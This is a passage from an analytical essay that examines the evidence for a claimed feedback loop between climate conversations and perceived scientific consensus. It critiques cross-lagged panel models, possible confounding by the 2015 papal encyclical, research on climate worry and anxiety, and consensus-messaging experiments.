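Sorjonen and colleagues propose a check of this sort that works with only two waves. A researcher estimates the effect of the earlier predictor on the change in the outcome three times, holding constant first the earlier outcome, then the later outcome, then neither. In the example with a 60% stable share, the estimates are 0.13, −0.13 and zero. The second is negative because, among people with the same October estimate, those who talked more tended to start higher and so appear to have fallen. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that climate talk undermines belief in the consensus. The check requires only the correlations among the four measurements, so anyone with the 2015 data could run it in an afternoon.

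This check would not be conclusive. *Questionable prospective effects on burnout and exhaustion*, which recommends a similar check run backwards in time, acknowledges that the reversed model is as open to bias as the original. A true effect may or may not survive the reversal. Still, if the coefficient for climate talk changed sign as easily as the one in the worked example, it would be hard to keep interpreting it as the effect of conversations.

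### What defenders of the model reply

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a direct reply to Lucas, disputes his verdict. Researchers can deal with confounders by measuring the likely ones and adjusting for them, or by adding unmeasured variables to the model that represent everything about a person that stays the same. The reply defends the first approach as reasonable in many settings and calls it premature to insist on the second everywhere. If party, schooling and interest in the news account for the whole connection between the stable parts of talk and consensus, a cross-lagged model that includes them is enough.

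This defence is sound, but it does not cover the 2019 study. Goldberg and colleagues say their model controls for earlier scores on the same variables, and they describe no controls for anything else, including ideology, party, education, age and attention to the news. The omission is odd because the survey evidently asked about several of these. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, analysed what is almost certainly the same 2015 panel and adjusted for college education, gender, race, age and party.

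Anyone could refit the loop with those five variables. If the coefficients hardly changed, the case for the loop would be somewhat stronger, and if they fell to zero, little of the case for it would remain. A partial fall would be harder to interpret. In the version of the example that reproduces the published coefficients, halving the correlation between the stable parts reduces the false effects to about 0.04 and 0.05, so an estimate that shrank by half after adjustment could still be entirely due to unmeasured confounders.

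Advocates of the ordinary model also defend it on the grounds that many psychological theories are about long-lasting differences between people, as Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. A model that sets those differences aside cannot use them to estimate an effect, so in their view it discards the relevant evidence.

This argument has some merit for climate talk. If the loop is real and had been running for ten years by 2015, some people would long since have settled into talking often and giving high estimates, and others into staying silent and giving low ones. These stable differences would correlate strongly because the loop had produced them. An analyst who removed them would remove most of the loop's effect and might find little left to explain between March and October.

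But researchers cannot identify that history with the ordinary model either, because the same lasting differences would appear if interest in the climate had produced both habits and neither had influenced the other. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend that researchers first define the causal effect they want to estimate, then choose the study design and analysis to fit it. The effect that matters for the advice to start talking is how much a person's views would change if they talked more than they otherwise would have. Lasting differences between talkers and non-talkers do not measure that change within a person.

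The third reply is that the critics' preferred remedy, the random-intercept model that Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed in their critique, has weaknesses of its own. The model includes a usual level for each person on each variable and tests for cross-lagged effects only among departures from that level. For the two people who both answered 70%, it would treat her March answer as ten points below her usual level and his as ten points above, and would no longer count their return to those levels as an effect of talk.

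The model does this by relying on assumptions that a researcher may not be able to check. Usami points to the assumption that a person's usual level is uncorrelated with their departures from it. This would be false if, for example, people with a lasting interest in the climate were also the people whose estimates were rising in 2015. Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022) tested both approaches in simulations in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*. The ordinary model gave biased estimates whenever an unmeasured confounder was present, as its critics say. Random-intercept models depended strongly on their particular assumptions, and were also biased when the data were generated in a way that didn't fit those assumptions.

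This also happens with real data. *Inconclusive prospective associations between self-esteem and internalizing symptoms* describes a study that used the random-intercept model and found that self-esteem and symptoms such as anxiety and depression each reduced the other over time. Reanalysis with other models gave decreasing associations in some cases and increasing ones in others. However, the simulations in *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data?* favour a cross-lagged model with fixed effects, which removes stable differences in a closely related way and performed well under a wide range of conditions.

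The case for the ordinary model is weak when a study has no covariates. In this dispute, the model's defenders mostly argue that adjusting for measured confounders can be enough, and nobody seems to argue that adjusting for earlier scores alone is usually enough.

### Why two waves are too few

Goldberg and colleagues could not have used the random-intercept model. They measured talk and perceived consensus in March and October, and those four measurements give ten numbers to work from: four variances and six covariances. The ordinary cross-lagged model has ten unknowns, of which three describe the March answers, four are the stability and cross-lagged coefficients, and three describe what those coefficients leave unexplained in October. The random-intercept model adds the variances of the two stable parts and the covariance between them, which makes thirteen unknowns, too many to estimate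 from ten numbers.

*The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* proves that with two waves, infinitely many combinations of stable differences and true effects imply exactly the same data, so the data cannot distinguish between them. A larger sample or more variables would not help. A third wave provides 21 numbers from which to estimate 20 unknowns, which is usually enough.

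A third wave helps because stable differences between people persist while passing influences fade. Suppose people's estimates in March and October correlate at 0.68. If nothing about people is fixed and each estimate carries over strongly into the next, the correlation between the first and third waves would be about 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46. If instead 60% of the variance is stable and a fifth of each temporary departure carries over, that correlation would be about 0.62. Both explanations produce the same correlation between the first two waves, so researchers need the third to tell which is closer.

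Climate researchers with enough survey waves have found some effects within people and failed to find others. Milfont and colleagues applied the random-intercept model to 14 annual waves of a New Zealand survey, from 2009 to 2022, in which 72,910 people answered at least once. They tested whether ideology shapes the belief that climate change is real and human-caused, or whether the belief shapes ideology. They measured ideology by social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy and inequality between groups, and right-wing authoritarianism, which combines deference to established authority with support for conventional values and coercive social control.

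People who scored high on either measure year after year also tended to hold weaker climate beliefs year after year. After the researchers separated out these stable differences, which the 2019 study could not do, a rise in a person's social dominance score above its usual level still predicted a fall in climate belief a year later. On seven-point scales, a one-point rise went with a fall of 0.047 points among women and 0.057 among men. A rise in climate belief likewise predicted a fall in social dominance, of 0.032 points among women and 0.028 among men, so the two formed a kind of feedback loop.

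The evidence for authoritarianism was weaker. Its effect on climate belief was small among men (0.017 points) and not significant among women. A weak effect among women had appeared with 13 waves of data, but it disappeared when the researchers added the fourteenth. Yet when Milfont and colleagues compared the same women with one another, authoritarianism was clearly linked to climate belief. Two traits can therefore be strongly correlated across people even when a change in one has almost no detectable effect on the other within a person.

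Milfont and colleagues review two earlier New Zealand studies that used the ordinary cross-lagged model on similar questions. In one, which followed 674 undergraduates over five months, denial of human-caused climate change predicted later social dominance, but not the reverse. In the other, over five years, environmental attitudes had a stronger effect on social dominance than it had on them. The random-intercept study instead found that ideology had the stronger effect. The studies also differ in their samples, questions and time intervals, so the choice of model may not fully explain the different results, but Hamaker and colleagues had warned that the ordinary model can make the weaker effect look like the stronger one.

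The New Zealand results give some support to the proclimate social feedback loop, because they show that small reciprocal effects involving climate beliefs can be real. They also raise some doubt about the evidence for it, because the effects were so small that measuring them with any precision took tens of thousands of people, and the 2019 study had 905 in its second wave.

### A papal encyclical between the waves

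News events could also be a shared cause, along with stable differences. Between March and October 2015, almost everyone in the United States had the chance to hear the same unusual climate news. On 18 June, Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first papal encyclical devoted to the environment, and in September he visited the country. The encyclical described "a very solid scientific consensus" on warming and called protecting nature a religious duty.

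The survey centres at Yale and George Mason studied its effect by returning in early October to a national sample they had already questioned in the spring. George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015) concluded that Americans, especially Catholics, had become more engaged with global warming and more concerned about it, and that the Pope's teachings had contributed. The dates and research centres match those of the 2019 study, so the loop estimate and the findings in *The Francis Effect* almost certainly come from the same respondents.

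Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* reports that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening rose from 62% to 66%. Among Catholics it rose from about two-thirds to three-quarters, and the share who were certain of it rose from 31% to 44%. Fifty-six per cent of Catholics had come across the Pope's views in the media, and 18% had heard at least a little about them in church. Thirty-five per cent said the Pope had influenced their own views, though most of these said only "a little".

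Before-and-after figures like these cannot separate the Pope's influence from that of anything else that happened that summer. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tried to isolate it by comparing Catholics who went to church at least weekly with everyone else in the panel, reasoning that those Catholics should have changed more if the encyclical mattered. The Catholics' views on whether governments, companies and citizens should do more about global warming did change more, by a statistically significant margin. They also became more inclined to see it as a religious issue, although the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.067).

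The encyclical had little visible effect on how certain churchgoing Catholics as a whole were that warming is happening. Among those who had been sceptical in March, weekly churchgoers became more certain than other sceptics, but the evidence is again weak (p = 0.079). This comparison has the same problem as the one between the two people who answered 70%. If churchgoing Catholics who gave sceptical answers in March were usually less sceptical than other people who gave the same answers, their answers would have moved further back towards belief by October even without the encyclical.

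The rest of the panel also changed their views a good deal on warming, the religious question and support for action. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy take this as a sign that the encyclical reached non-Catholics too, which would make their own estimates too low. In March, weekly Catholic churchgoers had not trusted the Pope on global warming significantly more than other people did (2.83 against 2.53 on a four-point scale), so he plausibly reached many people outside the church.

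### When a shared event would bias the loop

An event that raises everybody's estimate of the consensus by the same amount does no harm to the loop estimate. The constant in the equation absorbs it. The trouble starts if the event moved people by different amounts and the differences go along with how much they were talking in March. Let *S* stand for the amount by which the news raised a person's estimate:

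$$C_2 = a_C + s_C\,C_1 + k_C\,T_1 + S + e_C$$

If *S* grows by *d* percentage points with each step up the talk scale among people who began with the same estimate, the model will give k_C + *d* instead of the correct value, k_C. With the rough standard deviations used earlier, the published coefficient of 0.080 is about 2 points per step. The encyclical could therefore account for the whole coefficient if the news didn't change the estimates of people who never talked about the climate, but raised them by 2 points for those who talked rarely, 4 for those who talked occasionally, and 6 for those who talked often.

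This might happen because people who talk about the climate are more likely to notice an encyclical about it, and a headline quoting the Pope on scientific agreement would give them something to add to their next answer. The bias could also run the other way, if talkative people had already heard so much that they learned nothing from the news, while people who had never thought about the subject learned something. In that case *d* would be negative and the true effect of talk would be larger than the published one.

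The estimate for the other half of the loop, from perceived consensus to talking, would be biased if the news increased talking more among people who already thought the consensus was high. By the same conversion, the published coefficient of 0.100 means that people who first put the consensus at 90% moved about a fifth of a step further up the talk scale than people who first put it at 40%. The share of Americans who discussed global warming at least occasionally rose nine points that year, which amounts to about a tenth of a step for the average person, before counting any movement elsewhere on the scale. If most of that increase came from people who already knew about the consensus, and the news gave them a reason to bring it up, that would be enough to produce the coefficient.

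There is a hint that the response did vary in this way. For details of the survey, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy cite Myers and colleagues (2017), *Exposure to the Pope's climate change message activated convinced Americans*. According to its title, the message led Americans who were already convinced to engage in certain kinds of activism. Activism is not the same as talking about climate change, but if these people responded to the Pope by doing more, they may well have talked more too.

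Goldberg and colleagues do not mention the encyclical, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it affected their estimates. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. The October survey asked at least its Catholic respondents whether they had come across the Pope's views, so an analyst could estimate the loop separately for those who had and those who had not, or leave Catholics out. Controlling for exposure would be riskier, because some people will have heard about the encyclical from a friend, and for them exposure is one of the ways talking affects worry.

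A third wave would not have removed this problem. The random-intercept model removes stable differences between people, such as ideology or a lifelong interest in nature, but not the effect of an encyclical that reaches some people in one June. Two more waves in an uneventful year might show whether the coefficients depend on people having something in the news to talk about.

The encyclical is a more direct threat to the paths leading to belief and worry. Those paths connect changes over the same seven months, so the condition about earlier talk no longer applies. The encyclical could have produced the link between perceived consensus and worry if the news reached only some people and raised both in them. *Laudato Si'* was well suited to do that because it combined a statement of what scientists had found with a warning about what would follow. A Catholic who read about it in June and came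 away both more convinced that scientists agreed and more worried would have contributed to the published link, even if neither change caused the other.

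## The case that worry comes first

People who worry about climate change may bring it up because they want reassurance or hope to get a relative to take it seriously. They probably also read more about it and so learn how much scientists agree. If most climate talk starts with worry, urging unworried people to have the same conversations may achieve little.

Goldberg and colleagues report no path from earlier worry to later talk, so some of the 0.100 effect of perceived consensus on later talk could be due to worry. Suppose that, among people who talk equally often, those whose estimate of the consensus is one standard deviation higher are on average *w* standard deviations more worried. If *g* is the effect of worry on later talk, leaving worry out of the model adds *w* × *g* to the coefficient for perceived consensus.

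If *w* is 0.3, worry would need an effect of 0.33 on later talk to account for the whole 0.100. That would be a very large cross-lagged effect, and a medium-sized one of 0.07 would account for only 0.02. The worry people reported in March is therefore unlikely to explain this half of the loop alone. However, a single answer measures lasting worry imperfectly, so the real contribution of lasting worry could be larger.

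### What goes along with climate talk

Orr and colleagues studied what distinguishes Americans who discuss global warming from those who don't. According to the press release reprinted in Scimex's *Media coverage prompts more conversations about climate change* (2025), they analysed answers that 3,079 adults gave in 2020 and 2021. Worry, a sense of being at risk, hearing about global warming in the media, and perceived social norms all predicted more talk. The norms were the strongest predictor. They include what people think their family and friends do about global warming and expect of them.

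A later survey in the same series gives an idea of the size of these differences. George Mason University (2023) compared how many people in different groups discussed global warming with family and friends at least occasionally in December 2022:

| Comparison | Higher group | Lower group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears other people talk about it at least monthly, or less often | 76% | 22% | 54 |
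| Thinks family and friends make more effort to reduce it, or less | 66% | 20% | 46 |
| Thinks family and friends care more that the respondent acts, or less | 61% | 20% | 41 |
| Hears about it in the media at least monthly, or less often | 45% | 27% | 18 |
| Liberal Democrats, or conservative Republicans | 68% | 11% | 57 |

These are raw gaps, so they overlap. Liberal Democrats are more likely than conservative Republicans to have friends who care about the climate, so the same person often falls into several of the higher groups. The first row is also nearly circular, because anyone who discusses global warming with a friend will usually hear the friend discuss it too.

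The norms raise a similar problem. They are the strongest predictor of talk, but they may partly result from it, since people learn what their relatives think about the climate largely by talking to them. Worry is less open to this objection, because a person can become worried just by reading the news alone. But worry is evidently not enough to start a conversation, since so many worried Americans stay quiet. Many of them may be waiting for a sign that the people around them want to talk about climate change.

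Accounts of the study disagree about whether perceived scientific consensus predicts talking about climate change, which matters because the 2019 loop depends on it. The paper's abstract lists it among the significant predictors. Margaret Orr, the lead author, told the environmental news site The Revelator that she now highlights the consensus as one of the topics the study had found to correlate with conversation. The press release leaves it out. Kluger (2025) reports in the Time article *How To Encourage More People to Talk About Climate Change* that perceived consensus, certainty that warming is happening, and belief that humans cause it were not significant predictors across the whole sample.

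These accounts may be compatible. The researchers used three rounds of the survey, and perceived consensus could have predicted talk in one round, or in one part of the public, but not when all respondents were analyzed together. Every account lists worry as a predictor, so its link with talk seems more dependable than that of perceived consensus.

Orr suggested to Kluger that perceived consensus and the two beliefs could work indirectly, by making people worry, which then gets them talking. An analysis that holds worry constant would hide any such effect. It would also find no direct link between perceived consensus and talk if worried people both talked more and learned more about the science. The lack of a direct link therefore fits the gateway belief model as well as the view that worry comes first.

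### Why one survey cannot show direction

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 50 are worried about climate change before anyone discusses it. Then 60% of the worried people start discussing it, compared with 20% of the others. A survey finds 30 worried people who talk and 20 who don't, and 10 unworried people who talk and 40 who don't.

In a second town, nobody is worried at first, but 40 of the 100 adults happen to discuss the climate. Three quarters of those 40 become worried, and so do a third of the 60 who never discuss it. The four groups in the survey are the same sizes as in the first town, so no analysis of the answers could distinguish the two towns. Yet persuading ten more people to talk would make about four more people worried in the second town and none in the first.

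Orr and colleagues used cross-sectional data, meaning that they measured everything at one time. Their results therefore show only that Americans who were more worried, or who heard more about global warming, also talked about it more. The wording of the press release is mostly consistent with this, with phrases such as "may predict". But according to Scimex's headline, media coverage prompts conversations, and Orr told The Revelator that the study had found that more coverage increases conversation.

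Other reports made stronger claims. Kluger writes that the original surveys had not established whether these variables led to discussion or merely existed alongside it, but that the new study's statistical analysis determined which. The analysis could not have determined this because it used the same survey answers. The headline of EHN's *Most Americans worry about climate change* attributes the silence to fear of isolation, but the survey questions Kluger lists do not include one about fear. The EHN summary also says the study found that personal conversations can break the silence, but showing this would require a comparison over time or an experiment.

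### A loop between talk and anxiety

Chan, Tam and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether talking and worrying drive each other, in *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*. They surveyed people in the United States and China twice and fitted a cross-lagged panel model. In both countries, people with more climate anxiety in the first survey talked about climate change more in the second, and people who talked about it more in the first survey had more anxiety in the second.

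Chan and colleagues had reasons to expect that talking about climate change would increase worry and that worry would lead people to talk more. A conversation can expose people to alarming information and keep their attention on it. Anxiety can be a healthy response to a real threat and can move people to act, such as by raising the subject with others. The researchers conclude that talking and worrying may form a feedback loop.

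Chan and colleagues treat worry as both a cause and an effect in the feedback loop, whereas in the 2019 study it is only an outcome. Their result fits one finding from 2015, that Americans who began to talk more also became more worried, whether or not their estimate of the consensus changed.

With only two waves of data, this loop is open to the same objection as the first, that lasting differences between people could produce both effects. The Chinese result makes one such difference, American partisanship, less likely to be the whole explanation, because it can't explain the link between talk and anxiety in China.

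General anxiety is a more likely shared cause, because an anxious person may worry about the climate among other things and talk about whatever is on their mind. Watt (2026), in *Climate Anxiety Among Undergraduates at an R1 University in the United States*, surveyed 547 students and found that climate anxiety rose almost in proportion to scores on a standard general anxiety questionnaire. Climate anxiety was also higher among students who came across climate information more often, especially online and in class. This exposure may make students anxious, but anxious students may also look for such information.

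### How worry differs from anxiety

Goldberg and colleagues counted a rise in worry as a gain for public engagement, while Chan and colleagues treated a rise in climate anxiety as a possible harm. The same conversation could raise both in the same person, so it matters whether the two studies measured different feelings.

*Distinguishing climate change worry from state climate anxiety across 32 countries* (Lee, 2026) compares the two in a survey of 12,246 people. State anxiety is the anxiety a person feels at the time, rather than a general tendency to be anxious. State climate anxiety was more strongly associated than worry with life satisfaction and with scores on a short World Health Organization wellbeing questionnaire. Researchers therefore can't use a rise in worry to measure how much distress a conversation caused. The comparison doesn't show that climate anxiety lowers wellbeing,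 because unhappy people may simply become anxious more easily.

Dolan (2024), in *Public perceives “climate anxiety” more negatively than “worry” or “concern”*, describes a Norwegian study in which people reacted more negatively to "climate anxiety" than to the milder terms. Some people who tell pollsters they are worried might therefore not want to call themselves anxious.

Climate anxiety covers both anxious feelings about the climate and impairment, when those feelings interfere with a person's thinking or daily life. Tam and Chan, in a briefing on climate anxiety in China, report that people with either condition also had more symptoms of general anxiety and depression.

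In *From negative feelings to impairments* (2024), Chan, Lin and colleagues tested whether anxious feelings about climate change develop into impairments. They ran two studies with two waves each, one of 942 adults and one of 683 parents. Anxious feelings at the first wave predicted cognitive and emotional impairment, such as trouble concentrating or sleeping, at the second. Cognitive and emotional impairment at the first wave predicted functional impairment, such as difficulty with work or social life, at the second.

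This order suggests how talk could eventually do harm, by adding to feelings that later become disabling. But no one was followed through all the stages, which would take at least three waves. *From negative feelings to impairments* also found that, among the parents, general anxiety and anxious feelings about the climate predicted each other, so some of the progression may reflect worsening general anxiety.

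Few people seem to have climate anxiety badly enough to disrupt their lives. A doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, *Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?*, found very low levels of it in a survey of 700 Australian and New Zealand adults. Even if talk raised everyone's anxiety a little, most people would remain far from the point where it disrupted their lives. The risk would fall mainly on people already close to that point, and they may be among those who talk most often if anxiety does lead to talk.

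### How climate anxiety changes over months

Whether a distressing conversation does lasting harm depends partly on how long the distress lasts. In *Examining Climate Emotions That Accompany Personal Experiences Of Climate Change*, Ng, Ram and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,936 American adults up to five times, seven weeks apart, between July 2024 and February 2025. Each time, participants rated how much they had felt 11 emotions in the past week when thinking about climate change, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("a great deal"). Anxiety averaged 1.92, close to "somewhat", and showed no clear trend.

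The researchers scored each answer as a departure from that person's own average, which removes stable differences between people. Someone who felt more anxious than usual in one survey tended to be less anxious than usual in the next, with a coefficient of −0.34. Ng and colleagues take such results as a sign that people regulate their emotions, but they also acknowledge that the scoring itself produces negative coefficients. If a person answers only twice and is one point above their average the first time, they must be one point below it the second.

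The size of this built-in effect can be estimated. In the simplest case, where an anxious spell leaves no trace seven weeks later, a person with *T* surveys contributes a coefficient of

$$-\frac{1}{T-1}$$

That is −1 for two surveys and −0.25 for five. The average across the sample is about −0.38, close to the published −0.34, if people who answered more often get more weight and those who dropped out did not return. So the study offers little evidence that people actively calm themselves, but it suggests that most of an unusually anxious spell is over within seven weeks. If so, one upsetting conversation would do little lasting harm, though frequent ones might raise a person's usual level of anxiety, which this analysis sets aside.

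A spell of anxiety also had small effects on other emotions. When people were one point more anxious than usual, they were on average 0.07 points more afraid, 0.05 points sadder and 0.04 points less hopeful seven weeks later. Effects this small would be hard to notice in a single person, but Ng and colleagues found more such connections from anxiety than from any other emotion. They did not ask about conversations, so their results can't show whether talking caused any of these spells of anxiety.

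### When distress motivates and when it impairs

Some distress might be acceptable if it leads people to act. In the surveys by Ng and colleagues, people felt more determined than usual when they felt more anxious than usual (a within-person correlation of 0.35). But the extra determination did not last. Being more anxious than usual was followed seven weeks later by a change in determination of −0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero.

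How hope and determination changed after a rise in anxiety depended somewhat on how much people felt they had personally experienced the effects of climate change, such as floods or extreme heat. For people one standard deviation below average, the published coefficients imply that a one-point rise in anxiety was followed by a fall of about 0.09 points in hope and 0.05 in determination. For people one standard deviation above average, both rose by about 0.01 points. People who feel they have experienced little of climate change may find it harder to use their anxiety constructively, though the differences are small and the researchers describe their study as exploratory.

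The Massey thesis tested the link with behaviour directly, using a random-intercept model on five monthly waves of data. People who became more anxious about the climate did not go on to behave significantly more sustainably, and people who behaved more sustainably did not become significantly less anxious. A sample of 700 could miss a small effect in either direction. Still, the result counts against the common hopes that anxiety will push people into action and that action will then relieve it.

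There is some evidence that concern about the climate can harm wellbeing. McBride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) also had only two annual waves of data, from a New Zealand survey with 13,453 respondents. They found that people who were more concerned about the climate had slightly more psychological distress a year later, but no change in life satisfaction. They measured concern, which is milder than climate anxiety, so even a campaign that raised only worry might cause some distress.

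Researchers mostly respond to the risk with advice on how to talk. Orr and colleagues recommend that communicators mention solutions alongside reasons for worry, to prevent distress. This is sensible, but if the solutions are actions, the Massey results give little reason to expect that taking them will calm anyone. Lee asks communicators to consider the emotional tone of their messages, and Watt recommends support for anxious students as well as opportunities to get involved.

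Chan and colleagues are more cautious and call for research into the circumstances in which climate conversations are "an adaptive rather than a maladaptive strategy". That research could start with what people talk about, since friends may feel quite different after trading frightening headlines than after planning how to insulate a house.

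## What experiments show about each step

The three explanations predict much the same survey answers but different experimental results. Suppose researchers choose people at random and get them to discuss climate change more. If talk starts the loop, those people should then give higher estimates of the scientific consensus. If lasting differences between people produce the pattern, their estimates should not change, because random selection doesn't affect anyone's ideology or interest in the subject. If worry comes first, making people more worried should lead them to talk more, but the extra discussion should barely affect how worried they are.

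Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on the effects of telling people how much climate scientists agree, but very few on conversation. The evidence is therefore strongest for the part of the theory that does not involve talking.

### A dispute about students

Researchers have also disagreed about what panel data show for the step from perceived consensus to personal belief. In 2018 John Kerr and Marc Wilson surveyed 356 psychology students in New Zealand twice, about five months apart, and found that a student's estimate of the consensus did not predict later belief in climate change. They concluded that, in a more realistic setting than an experiment, these estimates do not strongly influence people's beliefs over time.

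Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* (2018). They fitted the same kind of model to the 2015 American panel that Goldberg and colleagues used a year later. Earlier perceived consensus predicted later belief (β = 0.24), and earlier belief predicted later perceived consensus (β = 0.16). The first effect held for both liberals (β = 0.35) and conservatives (β = 0.18).

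They also objected that nothing had changed in the New Zealand data, where the students' average estimate was 78% in the first wave and 79% in the second. This is a weak point, because an average can stay the same while some students move up and others move down. Their better point is that the students began with high estimates and strong beliefs, which leaves little variation to analyse. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. With 356 people, the standard error of such a coefficient would be roughly 0.04 or 0.05, so an effect of 0.24 would have been hard to miss.

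Like other two-wave panels, the American study can't rule out that stable differences between people produced its result. By the formulas for a false loop, these differences alone would produce estimates of 0.24 and 0.16 if they made up 44% of the variance in belief and 63% of the variance in perceived consensus, and the stable parts correlated at 0.70. That is a much stronger shared cause than was needed to explain the link between talk and consensus. It is still plausible, because anyone who thinks global warming is a hoax has reason to doubt that scientists agree on it.

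Van der Linden and colleagues found that the two answers correlated more strongly within a wave than across waves. They thought this could point to a common method factor, meaning something about how people answer a survey that pushes both answers the same way. They wrote that experiments give much stronger evidence about causal direction, and they encouraged researchers to run more of them.

In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), Kerr and Wilson gave psychology students information about the scientific consensus on climate change and the safety of genetically modified food. According to a later summary by van der Linden and colleagues, the information increased the students' own agreement with the consensus by raising their estimates of it. Kerr and Wilson found no such effect when they waited five months for students' estimates to change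 on their own, perhaps because students seldom learn much about climate scientists' views in that time.

### One sentence about climate scientists

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) reported the first national test of the gateway belief model in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. They surveyed 1,104 Americans and showed each person either one of 11 versions of the consensus message or no such message. The message raised estimates of the consensus by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

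Worry rose as well, by 4.48 points on a 100-point scale between the start and end of the survey. But the published before-and-after figures do not separate the people who read the message from the control group, so they can't show how much of the rise was due to it. The model's coefficients give a better idea. They link perceived consensus to worry directly (0.07), through the belief that climate change is happening (0.12 × 0.07) and through the belief that humans cause it (0.15 × 0.13):

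$$12.8 \times (0.07 + 0.12 \times 0.07 + 0.15 \times 0.13) \approx 1.3$$

By this calculation, the message accounts for less than a third of the rise. The rest may have come from the survey itself, which focused people's attention on the climate for several minutes before measuring their worry again.

Van der Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a larger sample of 6,301 Americans, split into two equal groups. They hid its purpose by adding questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film. One group read the usual 97% statement about climate scientists, while the other sorted words. This time the researchers published the changes in both groups.

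The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The fourth is calculated from them and shows how many standard deviations an outcome rises for each standard deviation the message adds to perceived consensus. The last column shows the same ratio as implied by the 2015 panel in Goldberg and colleagues' analysis.

| Outcome and scale | Change with message | Change without | Difference | Implied effect of perceived consensus | Same step in the panel |
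|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0 to 100) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 16.19 | – | – |
| Belief that warming is happening (1 to 7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1 to 7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Support for public action (1 to 7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 | – |

The message increased worry by 0.10 points, or about 0.055 standard deviations. It increased perceived consensus by 16.19 points, or 0.73 standard deviations, so its effect on worry was about 0.08 times its effect on perceived consensus, measured in standard deviations. People who only sorted words became 0.18 points more worried, so nearly two thirds of the rise among those who read the message would have happened without it.

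All five differences are statistically significant, and shared causes cannot explain them, because random assignment gave the two groups the same mix of ideologies and interests. Learning about the consensus makes people slightly more convinced and slightly more worried. But the step estimated from the experiment is about half as large as the panel estimate for the two beliefs, and about a third as large for worry. The papal encyclical may have inflated the panel figures. Beliefs may also take more than a few minutes to adjust to a new fact, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

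The division assumes that the message affected worry only by changing people's estimates. Random assignment determined who read the message, but not whose estimate changed or why. A reader could be alarmed to read that nearly all climate scientists have reached a conclusion, whatever her earlier estimate. Any such direct effect would mean that perceived consensus influences worry less than the table suggests.

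Conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, probably in part because they started lower. But their own beliefs and levels of worry did not reliably change more than liberals' did. A ten-point rise in a conservative's estimate therefore seems to change that person's own views less than the same rise changes a liberal's. This resembles the case of the Swedish relatives, who trusted the scientist they knew but continued to doubt the profession.

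### How far the result travels

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants. In the 20 samples that tested consensus messages, the messages strengthened climate attitudes by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). This effect is small. If we randomly picked one person who had read a consensus message and one who had not, the person who had read it would have the stronger attitude about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

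Messages on other themes were no more effective overall. The average effect of all pro-climate messages was 0.08, and their effect on support for policy was 0.01, or almost zero. Rode and colleagues found little sign that journals had left failed experiments unpublished, since small and large experiments gave similar results.

The largest test outside the United States is Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants. The usual message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, the two beliefs about climate change by between 0.06 and 0.10, and worry by 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10). It had no direct effect on support for public action. The participants were volunteers, and two thirds of them had university degrees. On average they underestimated the consensus by only 12 points, so they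 had less to learn from the message than the American public does.

Some participants read a stronger version of the message, which added that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. If people take their cue from scientists about how much to worry, this version should have worried them more than the plain message, but it made no difference. Participants probably learned little from the figure, since they had already guessed it to within about four percentage points on average.

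Averages over many countries can hide variation. In the 63-country experiment that also tested letters to future generations, emphasising the consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Among 63 countries, a few will show striking results by chance, so neither figure reliably predicts the effect of the next campaign in that country.

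Another experiment tested well-known climate messages on 13,000 Americans. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, *A registered report megastudy*, one of the most successful messages stressed the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates meant to undermine it. The messages changed beliefs but did not increase donations to environmental causes.

People are more likely to come across the 97% figure in passing than as a bare statement on a screen. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*. They put two sentences about the consensus near the end of an article on how climate change will make beer more expensive. Among 1,048 participants, this raised estimates of the consensus about as much as the bare statement did. Neither version changed any other climate attitude.

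That failure is only weak evidence against the gateway belief model. With about 260 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.09, which takes nearly 2,000 per group to detect reliably. Participants' estimates were also high to begin with, which left less room for them to rise. Participants still took in a fact mentioned in passing in a story about beer, which is encouraging for a theory of conversation.

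Study design may explain some of the inconsistency between experiments. *Counteracting climate denial* (Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall, 2024), a review of 65 articles, mentions the argument that asking people for their views before showing them a message sensitises them to it. Someone who guesses 60%, reads 97% and is then asked to guess again can tell what answer the researcher wants. Participants in the 2015 and 2019 experiments were asked both before and after the message. A control group accounts for the effect of answering twice, but not for a wish to please the researcher that only the message provokes.

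### Sceptical messages

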